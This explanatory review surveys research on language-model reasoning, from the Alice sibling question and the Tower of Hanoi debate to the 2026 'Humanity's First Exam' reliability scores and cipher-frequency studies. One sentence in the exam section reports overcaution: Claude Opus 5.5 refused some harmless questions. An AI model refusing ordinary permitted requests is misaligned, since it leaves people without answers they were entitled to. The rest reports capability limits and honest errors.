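slightly more than the 3.4 observed. Mirzadeh and colleagues answer that this is the wrong comparison, because someone who understands a question should solve it whatever the names are, and the spread should be close to zero. They have a point. Most of the models always chose the most probable next token, so when an answer went from right to wrong, it was the change in the text that did it. This is a demanding standard, however, and the paper offers only the belief that people would come close to meeting it.

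Small drops in accuracy can't establish the paper's broad conclusion that language models lack genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data. GPT-4o could not have scored 94.9% on problems with newly generated numbers by remembering old answers, so it must have carried out the calculations, although it may have learned the sequence of steps from similar problems. The results with irrelevant clauses are much better evidence of a shortcut. School problems rarely contain an unneeded number, so a model can do well in training by using every number it finds.

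### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) found much larger swings with a single question. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister, but models that get it wrong usually answer M.

The test used four pairs of numbers, three prompt styles and at least 30 attempts for each combination. GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. GPT-4o averaged 65% across all versions and prompts, and Claude 3 Opus averaged 43%. Most other models from early 2024 scored below 20%, and many never gave a correct answer.

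GPT-4's swing is too large to be due to chance. With 60 attempts per version, the standard error is at most 6.5 points. Taking the most common answer over many attempts would not help, because on the versions where GPT-4 did badly, the most common answer was wrong.

Control questions kept the family the same and changed only what the model had to find. One asked how many girls there are in total, which is again M + 1. Models that always failed the main question answered this one correctly nearly every time. They could therefore tell that Alice is a girl and add one to the number of sisters, but on the main question they failed to count her among her brother's sisters. Adding the redundant sentence "Alice is female" raised average accuracy, but accuracy still swung between versions.

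The versions differ both in their numbers and in whether brothers or sisters come first, so it's unclear which difference caused the swings. Neither should matter to someone who understands the question. The study also used few variations, as Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released just after the question became public, always answered three of the four versions correctly. It did much worse on a similar question: if Alice and Bob are siblings, Alice has three sisters and Bob has six brothers, how many brothers does Alice have? The researchers suspected that Anthropic had trained the model on data resembling the published question. To see whether such training could produce this pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples generated from the original template. Its accuracy on most versions of the original rose from near zero to near 100%, but it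 still did poorly on the question about Alice and Bob. If a model is released after a test question becomes famous, its success on that question is therefore weak evidence of reasoning ability unless it also solves new variations.

A revised version of the study added reasoning models, up to o3-mini from early 2025. They did much better on average, and o1-preview solved several of the harder family questions almost every time. None was consistent on a question about two overlapping circles of colleagues, in which only one number varies. For example, o3-mini scored above 90% with one number and below 10% with another. The question families in Kelly and colleagues' 2026 exam showed that newer models are still uneven in this way.

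### Longer tasks and easier puzzles

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made easy tasks longer. One task was to count how often each of several words occurs in a paragraph. With six words to count in a paragraph of at least 150 words, o1 solved 95% of the problems in at least one of five attempts, compared with 35% for DeepSeek R1 and 30% for GPT-4o. With three or more words to count in at least 2,000 words of text, o1 fell below 40%.

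In a logic task, models had to pick which of four assignments of true and false makes a formula true. When the formula's nesting depth rose from 4 to 12, the accuracy of o1 and R1, which date from 2024 and early 2025, fell from 100% to 35%. Guessing would give 25%. Most settings had only 20 problems, so small differences between models mean little.

Malek and colleagues call the longer tasks more tedious rather than more difficult. For a system that sometimes slips, though, more steps make a correct answer less likely. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a task of *T* steps succeeds with probability pᵀ. A model that gets 99% of steps right would complete 10 steps 90% of the time and 100 steps only 37% of the time. Falling accuracy on longer tasks is thus good evidence about reliability, but doesn't show that the model has failed to understand the task. (Some of the errors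 were of another kind. On large formulas, models often looked for a quick way to rule out answers or simply guessed.)

The second half of the study is more informative because it makes problems *easier*. Malek and colleagues slightly edited each of 97 well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

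The chameleons can't all become maroon. A meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons were maroon, the purple and yellow counts would both be zero, and so would their difference. This is possible only if some pair of counts starts with a difference divisible by three, but the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4.

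The simplified version has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, leaving every chameleon maroon. If models failed because of difficulty, they should do better on this version. A model that has learned the famous puzzle and its solution may do worse, because nearly all the text suggests the old answer.

A model might fail the simplified puzzle because it can't do even the easy reasoning. To check, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the simplified puzzles with new settings and wording but the same logic. The chameleons became fans of three football clubs, and when fans of two different clubs meet, they switch to the third.

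| Model (2025 scores, 64 puzzles) | Original | Simplified | Simplified and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this test did better on the reworded puzzles than on the simplified ones. GPT-4o solved about 12 more of the reworded puzzles, which is hard to explain except by interference from the familiar text. o3 solved only about three more, and it did no worse on the simplified puzzles than on the originals. On the full set of 97, however, where people graded the answers, o3's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, and GPT-4o's fell from 75.3% to 19.6%.

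The written solutions also support recall as an explanation. Graders found material wrongly carried over from the original puzzle in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes", but it reworked the argument about remainders without using the simpler fact that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. Recall doesn't explain every error, since o1 still missed 41% of the reworded puzzles, which were supposed to be obvious. Current models still sometimes answer the well-known version of a puzzle, but this caused only a small share of their errors in the 2026 exam.

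### The Illusion of Thinking and the replies to it

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, set off a much bigger argument. It tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size could be controlled. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of disks, but the shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves: 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

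Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to about zero with more. Near that point they wrote shorter chains of thought, even though they were well below the length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and might be near a fundamental barrier.

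The best-known reply, Lawsen (2025), began partly as a joke, and the AI model Claude Opus wrote most of it. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* correctly pointed out that the Apple team had scored models as failing unsolvable cases of River Crossing, another of the puzzles. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple team has since removed these cases.

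Lawsen also argued that models run out of room to write. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 disks but not 13, and the Apple team also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the final list of moves for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. He argues instead that models choose to stop early, citing one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This could explain short answers but not illegal moves, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

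Accumulated slips are a better explanation, but they don't fully fit the results either. If the first error comes on average at move 40, the model makes an error on about 2.5% of moves. At that rate it would finish the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle only about 46% of the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always finished it. The error rate per move therefore seems to rise with puzzle size. This calculation is rough, because the move-40 figure may not describe Claude alone. Random token sampling isn't the main cause of the errors, because DeepSeek R1 did slightly worse at eight disks when Shojaee and colleagues turned sampling off.

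Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, so no single answer had to be long. It still struggled with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

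On River Crossing, by contrast, the same model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. This puzzle can be solved by repeating an easy cycle in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where solutions are far shorter but few sequences of moves work. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues thus showed that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, and that a long answer does not by itself make a reasoning model collapse.

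Some of Apple's claims hold up. Reasoning models of early 2025, working without tools, failed on puzzles well within their output limits, even with a correct method in the prompt. The result for Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces swap sides along a line, is especially hard to dismiss. Models failed with four pieces of each colour, which takes only 24 moves, and did no better when given the method. The River Crossing results for six or more pairs don't hold up, and four puzzles and a handful of models are far too little evidence to infer a fundamental barrier.

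Lawsen's remaining objection is that asking a model to write out its moves tests typing rather than reasoning. He asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and nearly all the programs worked, though he ran few trials. This shows that the models could produce the method, but it's weaker evidence that they could have worked it out, because such programs are common in textbooks and online. Shojaee and colleagues reply that following a method should be easier than finding one, so a failure to follow it is informative. Both are right, but about different abilities. The long puzzles test whether a model can apply a known rule many times while keeping track of the position, and they provide little evidence about whether it can find a plan.

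*LEAD* (March 2026) gives models the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and has them write both the move and the resulting position at each step. Researchers can then tell whether a model chose the wrong move or chose the right move but recorded the new position incorrectly.

In September 2025, *BeyondBench* (2025) reported that most open models still solved the Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks and failed completely from six. Two months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) described MAKER, a system of language models that completed a task of more than a million steps without a mistake. The Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks takes just over a million moves. Unreliable steps therefore don't set a fixed limit on what a system built from such models can do.

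A single model working without tools still has this weakness on other long tasks. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) used circuit problems of adjustable depth to test Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model. At depth 127 each solved 3 of 100, and at depth 255 Opus solved none and Sol solved one. When the models could run code, 44 of 50 answers were right, compared with 1% without tools in the same setting. The collapse persisted in far stronger models than those Apple tested, but a model that can write and run a program may avoid it.

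### People are also swayed by content

People's reasoning also depends on a problem's content, so errors that appear when only the content changes are not enough to show that a system can't reason. For example, the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, but the mistake is easy to miss because the conclusion is true. The mistake is obvious when the argument is about dogs instead of roses. Psychologists call this influence of content on reasoning a *content effect*.

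*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people and language models on three tasks: judging whether a conclusion follows from two premises, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the Wason selection task, in which the solver picks the cards to turn over to check an "if … then" rule. Both people and models were more accurate when the content supported the correct logical inference. The accuracy levels are out of date because the models are from 2022, but since people show the effect too, it still does not by itself mean that a model is not reasoning.

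People found the altered cognitive reflection problems easier than the originals, but GPT-4 did far worse on them, so greater difficulty for people doesn't explain its failure. Each altered test needs a human comparison on the same items, because a change can affect people and models in opposite directions.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested for content effects in nested sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". The test sentences had up to six levels of nesting, and the reader has to match each noun with the right verb. The paper compared plausible sentences with implausible ones, such as one in which a mailman seats a waiter. A model that relied only on grammar would do equally well on both.

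Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 80% of the questions correctly at one level of nesting and between 24% and 52% at six. Plausibility made little difference at the first two levels. From the third level, the models did better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, and by the sixth the average gap was more than nine points. The models seem to have relied more on what usually happens as the grammar became harder to follow. Reasoning versions of the same models were more accurate, though in some chains of thought they still chose the plausible event over the one in the sentence.

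The implausible sentences may also be harder to parse, which could explain part of the gap. Each noun is paired with another noun's verb, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". Rare verbs and stranded prepositions make it harder to see where one clause ends, whether or not the event is plausible. On questions about the consequences of an action, plausible content lowered accuracy, which doesn't fit a simple preference for familiar events.

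Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 volunteers on eight of the sentences, with up to four levels of nesting. Plausibility helped people at some levels and hindered them at others, whereas the models' advantage on plausible sentences grew steadily. With only three people per sentence, the pilot is too small to establish that people and models differ.

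## How often current models fail easy questions

Many of the tests with altered problems used models from 2024 or early 2025, and the best models now make far fewer mistakes on elementary questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (24 November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measures how many mistakes remain. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, with 316 questions that include an image and 228 that are text only. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

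The researchers collected elementary errors that people had shared on social media and sorted them into 23 narrow skills. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, for each skill. A seed had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd. The researchers gave each candidate question to five models, four times per model, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong.

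Next they wrote variants of each seed, changing details such as the names, the clause order or the picture layout, and kept only variants that at least one of seven models got wrong. After the human test and the audit, each remaining family had one seed and three variants, and the families covered 20 of the skills.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, none of which could use search or code. Sixteen came out after the question writing ended, so the writers could not have picked questions because those particular models failed them.

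### Right once or right every time

Each model answered every question six times. The simplest score is the share of single answers that are right, and the five best models reached 96% to 98%. The main score is much stricter. It estimates the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times. If a model gave *c*ⱼ right answers out of six on question *j*, its score for the family is

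$$\text{family score} = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Each fraction is the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right. It equals 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for three or fewer. A model that gives 23 right answers out of 24 therefore scores only 33% for that family.

On this measure the five best models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The margins of error are about four to six points either way, so the order among these five is not settled. Small differences on single answers become large ones on the family score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on families. (Refusals account for 4.4 points of that. Opus 5.5 declined to answer some harmless questions, and the exam counts a refusal as a failure.)

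Requiring all 16 answers to be right inevitably lowers the score. If a model got each answer right with probability *a*, independently of the others, its family score would be *a*¹⁶. The five best models would then average about 60%, but they scored 85.8%, so their errors must be concentrated in some families.

Errors could cluster on particular questions, so that a model that fails a question once tends to fail it again. They could also cluster in particular families, so that a model that fails one variant tends to fail the others. To distinguish these two patterns, let *r* be the chance that a model answers a question correctly in all four attempts. If errors clustered on questions but not in families, the family score would be *r*⁴.

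| Model | Single answers right | Family score if all errors were independent (*a*¹⁶) | Family score if errors bunched only on questions (*r*⁴) | Actual family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
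| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 8% | 18.6% |

For the five best models, accounting for how errors cluster on particular questions raises the expected score from about 60% to about 83%, and clustering within families of close variants accounts for only the remaining two or three points. When one of these models fails a question, it is therefore likely to fail it again, but only slightly more likely than usual to fail its close variants. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored more than twice what clustering on questions alone would predict, so missing skills probably explain more of its errors than they do for the best models.

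GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case of a model failing the same questions repeatedly. It got 97.8% of single answers right, and allowing it four tries at each question raised this only to 97.9%. It failed about 11 of the 544 questions nearly every time and almost never failed the rest, so asking it again, or taking the most common of several answers, would barely help. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it got right only on some tries.

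Different models also fail the same questions more often than chance would predict. In families of questions where at least three models made errors, the most-missed question accounted for 61% of the failed answers on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model had missed questions in the family at random.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most tasks that have many steps. If errors are independent, a model with 97% accuracy at each step would fail more than half of 23-step tasks. If errors instead cluster on particular questions, a system may run for much longer when it repeats a step it handles well, but may fail every time if the task includes a step it handles badly.

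### Pictures are the main weakness

Kelly and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, read a failed response for each question that each model missed and label the cause of the error. It attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). A second AI judge chose the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of wrong answers to perception.

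That 73% partly reflects the make-up of the exam, since 58% of its questions have images. But the average question with an image still produced at least about twice as many wrong answers as the average text question. Flaws in the images are probably not the main problem, since people did better on the visual questions than on any other category. They could still have contributed, because an AI model generated most of the images and such pictures can contain oddities.

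The figure also reflects weak models more than strong ones. The two weakest models gave a third of all the wrong answers, and the five best together gave only 9%. Perception is no longer an obvious weak spot for every leading model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on vision, slightly above its score on reasoning and language, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4% on vision and 83.3% on both of the mainly text-based categories.

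Longer reasoning before the answer helps much less with pictures than with text. These are the family scores of two of the best models at their lowest and highest tested settings for reasoning effort:

| Kind of question | Gemini 4 Carbon, low effort | Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | GPT-6.2 Astra, low effort | GPT-6.2 Astra, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and step-by-step procedures | 55.1% | 97.5% | 57.2% | 98.3% |
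| Reasoning and language | 63.1% | 83.7% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Space and position | 67.9% | 73.1% | 72.3% | 90.1% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% | 83.7% | 90.2% |

Averaged over all 18 models, more effort raised the family score by 28.5 points on questions with strict constraints on the answer, but by only 1.9 points on counting objects and 2.0 points on reading arrows and pointers. A plausible reason is that written steps let a model work through a word letter by letter but can't restore a detail the model missed in the picture.

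A little reasoning may still help with images. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 14.9% on vision with no reasoning and 30.5% at low reasoning effort, but high effort did not raise the score further.

### How far the questions were selected for failure

The failure rates on this exam, 2% to 4% for the five best models, are probably higher than the rates on ordinary easy questions. The exam excluded any question that every model on the panel answered correctly four times, and most ordinary easy questions are presumably like that. The researchers don't report how many candidate questions they rejected as too easy, so the size of the difference is unknown.

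The filter was loose in that one wrong answer in 20 was enough for a question to pass, and the panel included a small, cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If every answer had a 3% chance of being wrong, a question would pass 46% of the time by luck. The exam therefore mixes questions that contain a real difficulty with questions that some model happened to get wrong once.

In mid-2026, a determined writer who had one question that a model got wrong could usually write several similar ones that also made a model fail. The researchers couldn't write four such variants for only six of their 321 seed questions, which they discarded.

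Selection also distorts comparisons between older and newer models. The questions were selected partly because the models on the panel failed them, so those models' scores are too low, and comparing later models with them would exaggerate the progress. Comparing Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5.2 is fairer because both came out after the question set was complete. The family score rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between them, so scores are still rising quickly, at least for that line of models.

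There is no human result to compare with the strict score, because people answered only the seed questions, once each. If their errors were independent, people with 90.8% accuracy would get four questions in a row right about 68% of the time and 16 in a row about 21% of the time. Those figures are surely too low, since human errors also cluster and a person who sees a question again can remember the answer. Still, the exam provides no evidence that unaided people would beat the best models on the family score.

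### SimpleBench and uneven ability

SimpleBench, an older test of the same general kind, has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and misleading wording. Its human comparison group, people with no specialist knowledge, scored 83.7%. An early version of its website listed results for 13 models, including 41.7% for o1-preview. Gemini 3 Pro Preview later led with 76.4%, and Claude Fable then reached 81.9%.

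The sentence that said people outperformed every tested model has since been crossed out, as have the words "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle. This implies that at least one model has matched the human baseline.

The human baseline is too rough for the exact date when models overtook it to mean much. It comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a short description of the test. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of nine people would have a standard error of about 3.3 points, which is more than the 1.8 points between Claude Fable and the baseline. Even so, the best models have improved greatly, from getting fewer than half of these questions right to doing about as well as a small group of ordinary people.

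People and models with the same average score can make very different mistakes. In Humanity's First Exam, models tended to do worse on the skills that people did better on, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 skills. (The human figures come from the full set of 315 candidate seeds and the models' figures from the final 136, so only the order of the skills is comparable.) Within the final set, models did no better on the seeds that all four people solved than on those that only three solved. A list of questions that people always get right will therefore still contain some that a leading model misses, even if the model has the higher average.

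This unevenness is called *jagged intelligence*, a term that the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used in 2024 and that Kaggle, the site that hosts the exam, used when announcing the exam. Even though models fail easy questions, AI has helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow, as Kelly and colleagues point out.

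### Missing ability or unreliable use

Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these questions, the cause is rarely a lack of ability. Part of their argument is that the twelve best models got at least one of 16 answers right in essentially every family. This is weak evidence, because a model guessing at random among four options would do so 99% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which failed 31% of single attempts, got at least one answer right in 98.8% of families.

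The many families in which a model missed only one of the four questions are much better evidence, provided that the four are equally hard, which may not always be true. In the family with the neon sign, the other questions ask for the colours of the second letter of each word, of every vowel, and of the second consonant of each word, and finding the second consonant takes an extra step. Seeds and variants had similar scores on average, but one question in a family could still be harder than the rest, which may explain some isolated failures.

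The effect of reasoning effort on text questions supports the same conclusion. Gemini 4 Carbon's mathematics score rises from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort. Its weights are the same at both settings, so the model has no extra knowledge at high effort, only more steps in which to apply the knowledge it has.

The judge found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure, 111 of them from the smallest models. In 42 of these cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

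Perception is the main exception. Extra reasoning barely improves counting or reading arrows, and mistakes on these tasks make up much of the remaining errors. Still, the models are seldom completely unable to do them. Of 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses, typically off by one, and partly hidden or overlapping objects were a recurrent problem.

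## Training data: frequency studies and models trained on controlled data

In the 2026 exam, different models tended to fail the same question, even when they could answer its close variants. This may be partly because developers train their models on much of the same internet text. Some researchers estimate how common a task or an answer is online and check whether finished models do better on the common ones. Others train a model on data they control and change one thing at a time. Controlled training gives much better evidence about causes, but nearly all such experiments use small models.

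### Predicting errors from probability

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the fact that models learn mainly by predicting the next word (autoregression) to predict where they would make mistakes. They expected higher accuracy when the task is common online, when the right answer is probable text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable text. They expected this even for tasks with a fixed rule and only one right answer.

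Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". People often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers in online forums. Anyone who can undo a shift of 13 by counting letters should also be able to undo a shift of 2.

GPT-4, answering directly, decoded 82% of sentences whose letters had been shifted by 1 place in the alphabet, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were also the three most common in C4, a large collection of web text. Having to count further through the alphabet can't explain this pattern, because GPT-4 did far better with a shift of 3 than with a shift of 2.

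GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. On rot-13, its accuracy fell from 51% for ordinary sentences to 13% for jumbled words. When the researchers changed one word to make a sentence odd but still grammatical, GPT-4 often restored the expected word. For example, it replaced "owl" with "own" when decoding "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" With a shift of 10, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be".

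The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), explains these errors with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

P(output) is how probable the answer is as a piece of text, and P(input | output) is how well the coded message fits that answer. For a cipher, the fit should be 1 for the right sentence and 0 for every other, so P(output) should not matter. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly also assigns some fit to sentences that are nearly right. Suppose it gives the "owl" sentence a fit of 0.9 and the "own" sentence only 0.02, but the "own" sentence is 1,000 times more probable as text. The product is then about 22 times larger for "own" than for "owl".

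This calculation describes how a good text predictor should behave when it is unsure. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that networks carry it out. It also explains the Shakespeare output: if a model has almost no grasp of a cipher, the fit hardly distinguishes one sentence from another, so the model produces text that is probable in general.

Other tasks showed similar differences. GPT-4 correctly joined the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but the second letters only 3% of the time. The journal version tested five models, and Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, which suggests it had a more general method. Even so, its accuracy was highest for a shift of 13.

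### What frequency may stand in for

Common tasks may also be easier, so frequency alone may not explain why models do better on them. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often, but people also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards. As a check, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 sort numbers in ascending and descending order, which web text mentions about equally often, and it scored 82% and 80%. But sorting numbers in descending order isn't much harder than sorting them in ascending order, so either frequency or difficulty could explain the results.

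*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) separated the effects of frequency and difficulty using shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Moving each letter one place forward undoes a shift of 25, so decoding a shift of *k* takes only the smaller of *k* and 26 − *k* steps per letter. A shift of 13 takes the most steps, but it is also the most common. When GPT-4 decoded words letter by letter, its accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, except for a sharp increase at 13. In a statistical model of the results, the number of steps, the frequency of the shift and the probability of the answer each predicted accuracy after controlling for the other two.

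Frequency therefore has an effect that simplicity can't explain, but a count of web mentions is a rough measure of it. C4 is not GPT-4's training set. Also, GPT-4 decoded shifts of 1 and 3 better than rot-13 when it answered directly, even though rot-13 is far more common in C4. McCoy and colleagues note that the smaller shifts appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers, while rot-13 appears mostly in forums. How clearly the training text demonstrates a method may matter more than how often the method occurs.

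GPT-4 also had the basic ability the task required. When Prabhakar and colleagues gave it the same problem with numbers in place of letters, its accuracy was nearly perfect, compared with an average of 32% when it decoded letters step by step. Sometimes it decoded every letter correctly and then wrote a different word. For example, it might decode S, T, A and Z but answer "STAY". With a shift of 4, it made this kind of error on 14 of 100 improbable answers and 7 of 100 probable ones. Some models in the 2026 exam similarly worked out the right result and then gave a different final answer.

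Training for reasoning reduced these effects but did not remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones, though it used far more tokens on the second kind. The gap between common and rare tasks reappeared when the tasks were harder, such as when all the words to be sorted began with "i". On ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so current ones would probably score higher.

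### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest puzzles

Researchers who choose all of a model's training data don't have to estimate what it was trained on. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small transformer on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. Each training text listed the 16 squares of a random board and then the moves a fixed algorithm used to solve it. The model was trained on a million of these texts and nothing else.

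The model then solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards, and in all but four cases it made exactly the moves the algorithm would have made. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made several unnecessary moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It did the same with a board already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain these errors.

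Nearly solved boards are easy for people, but only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards probably include none. The model had almost certainly never seen a nearly solved board as the starting board. Every training text ended with nearly solved boards, though, and the model handled those positions well when it reached them through a long series of moves. A model can therefore carry out a step reliably as part of a long solution and fail when that step is the whole problem.

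### Matching fragments of a calculation

A model may also seem to have learned a general procedure when it is combining familiar pieces. Dziri, Lu and colleagues investigated this in *Faith and Fate* (2023) by drawing a *computation graph* for each problem. Its nodes are the numbers in the calculation, and its arrows show which results each step uses.

Multiplying 36 by 8 starts with 6 × 8 = 48, which gives a final digit of 8 and a carried 4. Then 3 × 8 = 24, and adding the carried 4 makes 28, so the product is 288. The same steps appear in the long multiplication of 36 × 28 and 36 × 48, where 36 × 8 is the first row. A model that has stored these steps can get that row right without using a general method. It can also get the last digit of the whole product right from the last digits of the two numbers, even if it can't do the rest.

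GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. Researchers then trained GPT-3 further on 1.8 million multiplications. It did very well on new problems similar to those in training, which included three-digit numbers times three-digit numbers and two-digit numbers times four-digit numbers. It was right only 2% of the time when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit number.

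There are 810,000 problems that multiply two three-digit numbers, and another 810,000 that multiply a four-digit number by a two-digit one. A set of 1.8 million examples is large enough to cover most of these problems, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence of a general method. There are 8.1 million problems that multiply a four-digit number by a three-digit one, and they need longer combinations of steps. Dziri and colleagues also found that larger parts of a test problem's computation graph had usually appeared in training when the model answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly.

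That is good evidence that familiar fragments help, though problems with common fragments may also be easier, for instance by involving fewer carries. The failure on longer numbers is harder to interpret, because the architecture and training of transformers also make multiplication difficult for them to learn. The model may have lacked the necessary fragments, or it may have had them but been unable to align them at a new length.

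### Why longer training helped comparison but not composition

Wang, Yue and colleagues asked whether much longer training would produce a general method. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), they trained small transformers on invented facts and tested whether the networks could combine those facts without writing intermediate steps. In *grokking*, accuracy on new examples rises long after the network has learned to answer all its training examples.

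One task was composition. If Ann's mother is Beth and Beth's employer is Corex, then the employer of Ann's mother is Corex. The other task was comparison. If Ann is 40 and Ben is 35, then Ann is older. The training data contained every individual fact, but some of those facts never appeared in a question that required combining facts.

After prolonged training, the networks could answer new questions that combined facts, as long as those facts had appeared in other combined questions. When facts had appeared in training only on their own, the networks learned to compare them but never to compose them, however long training continued.

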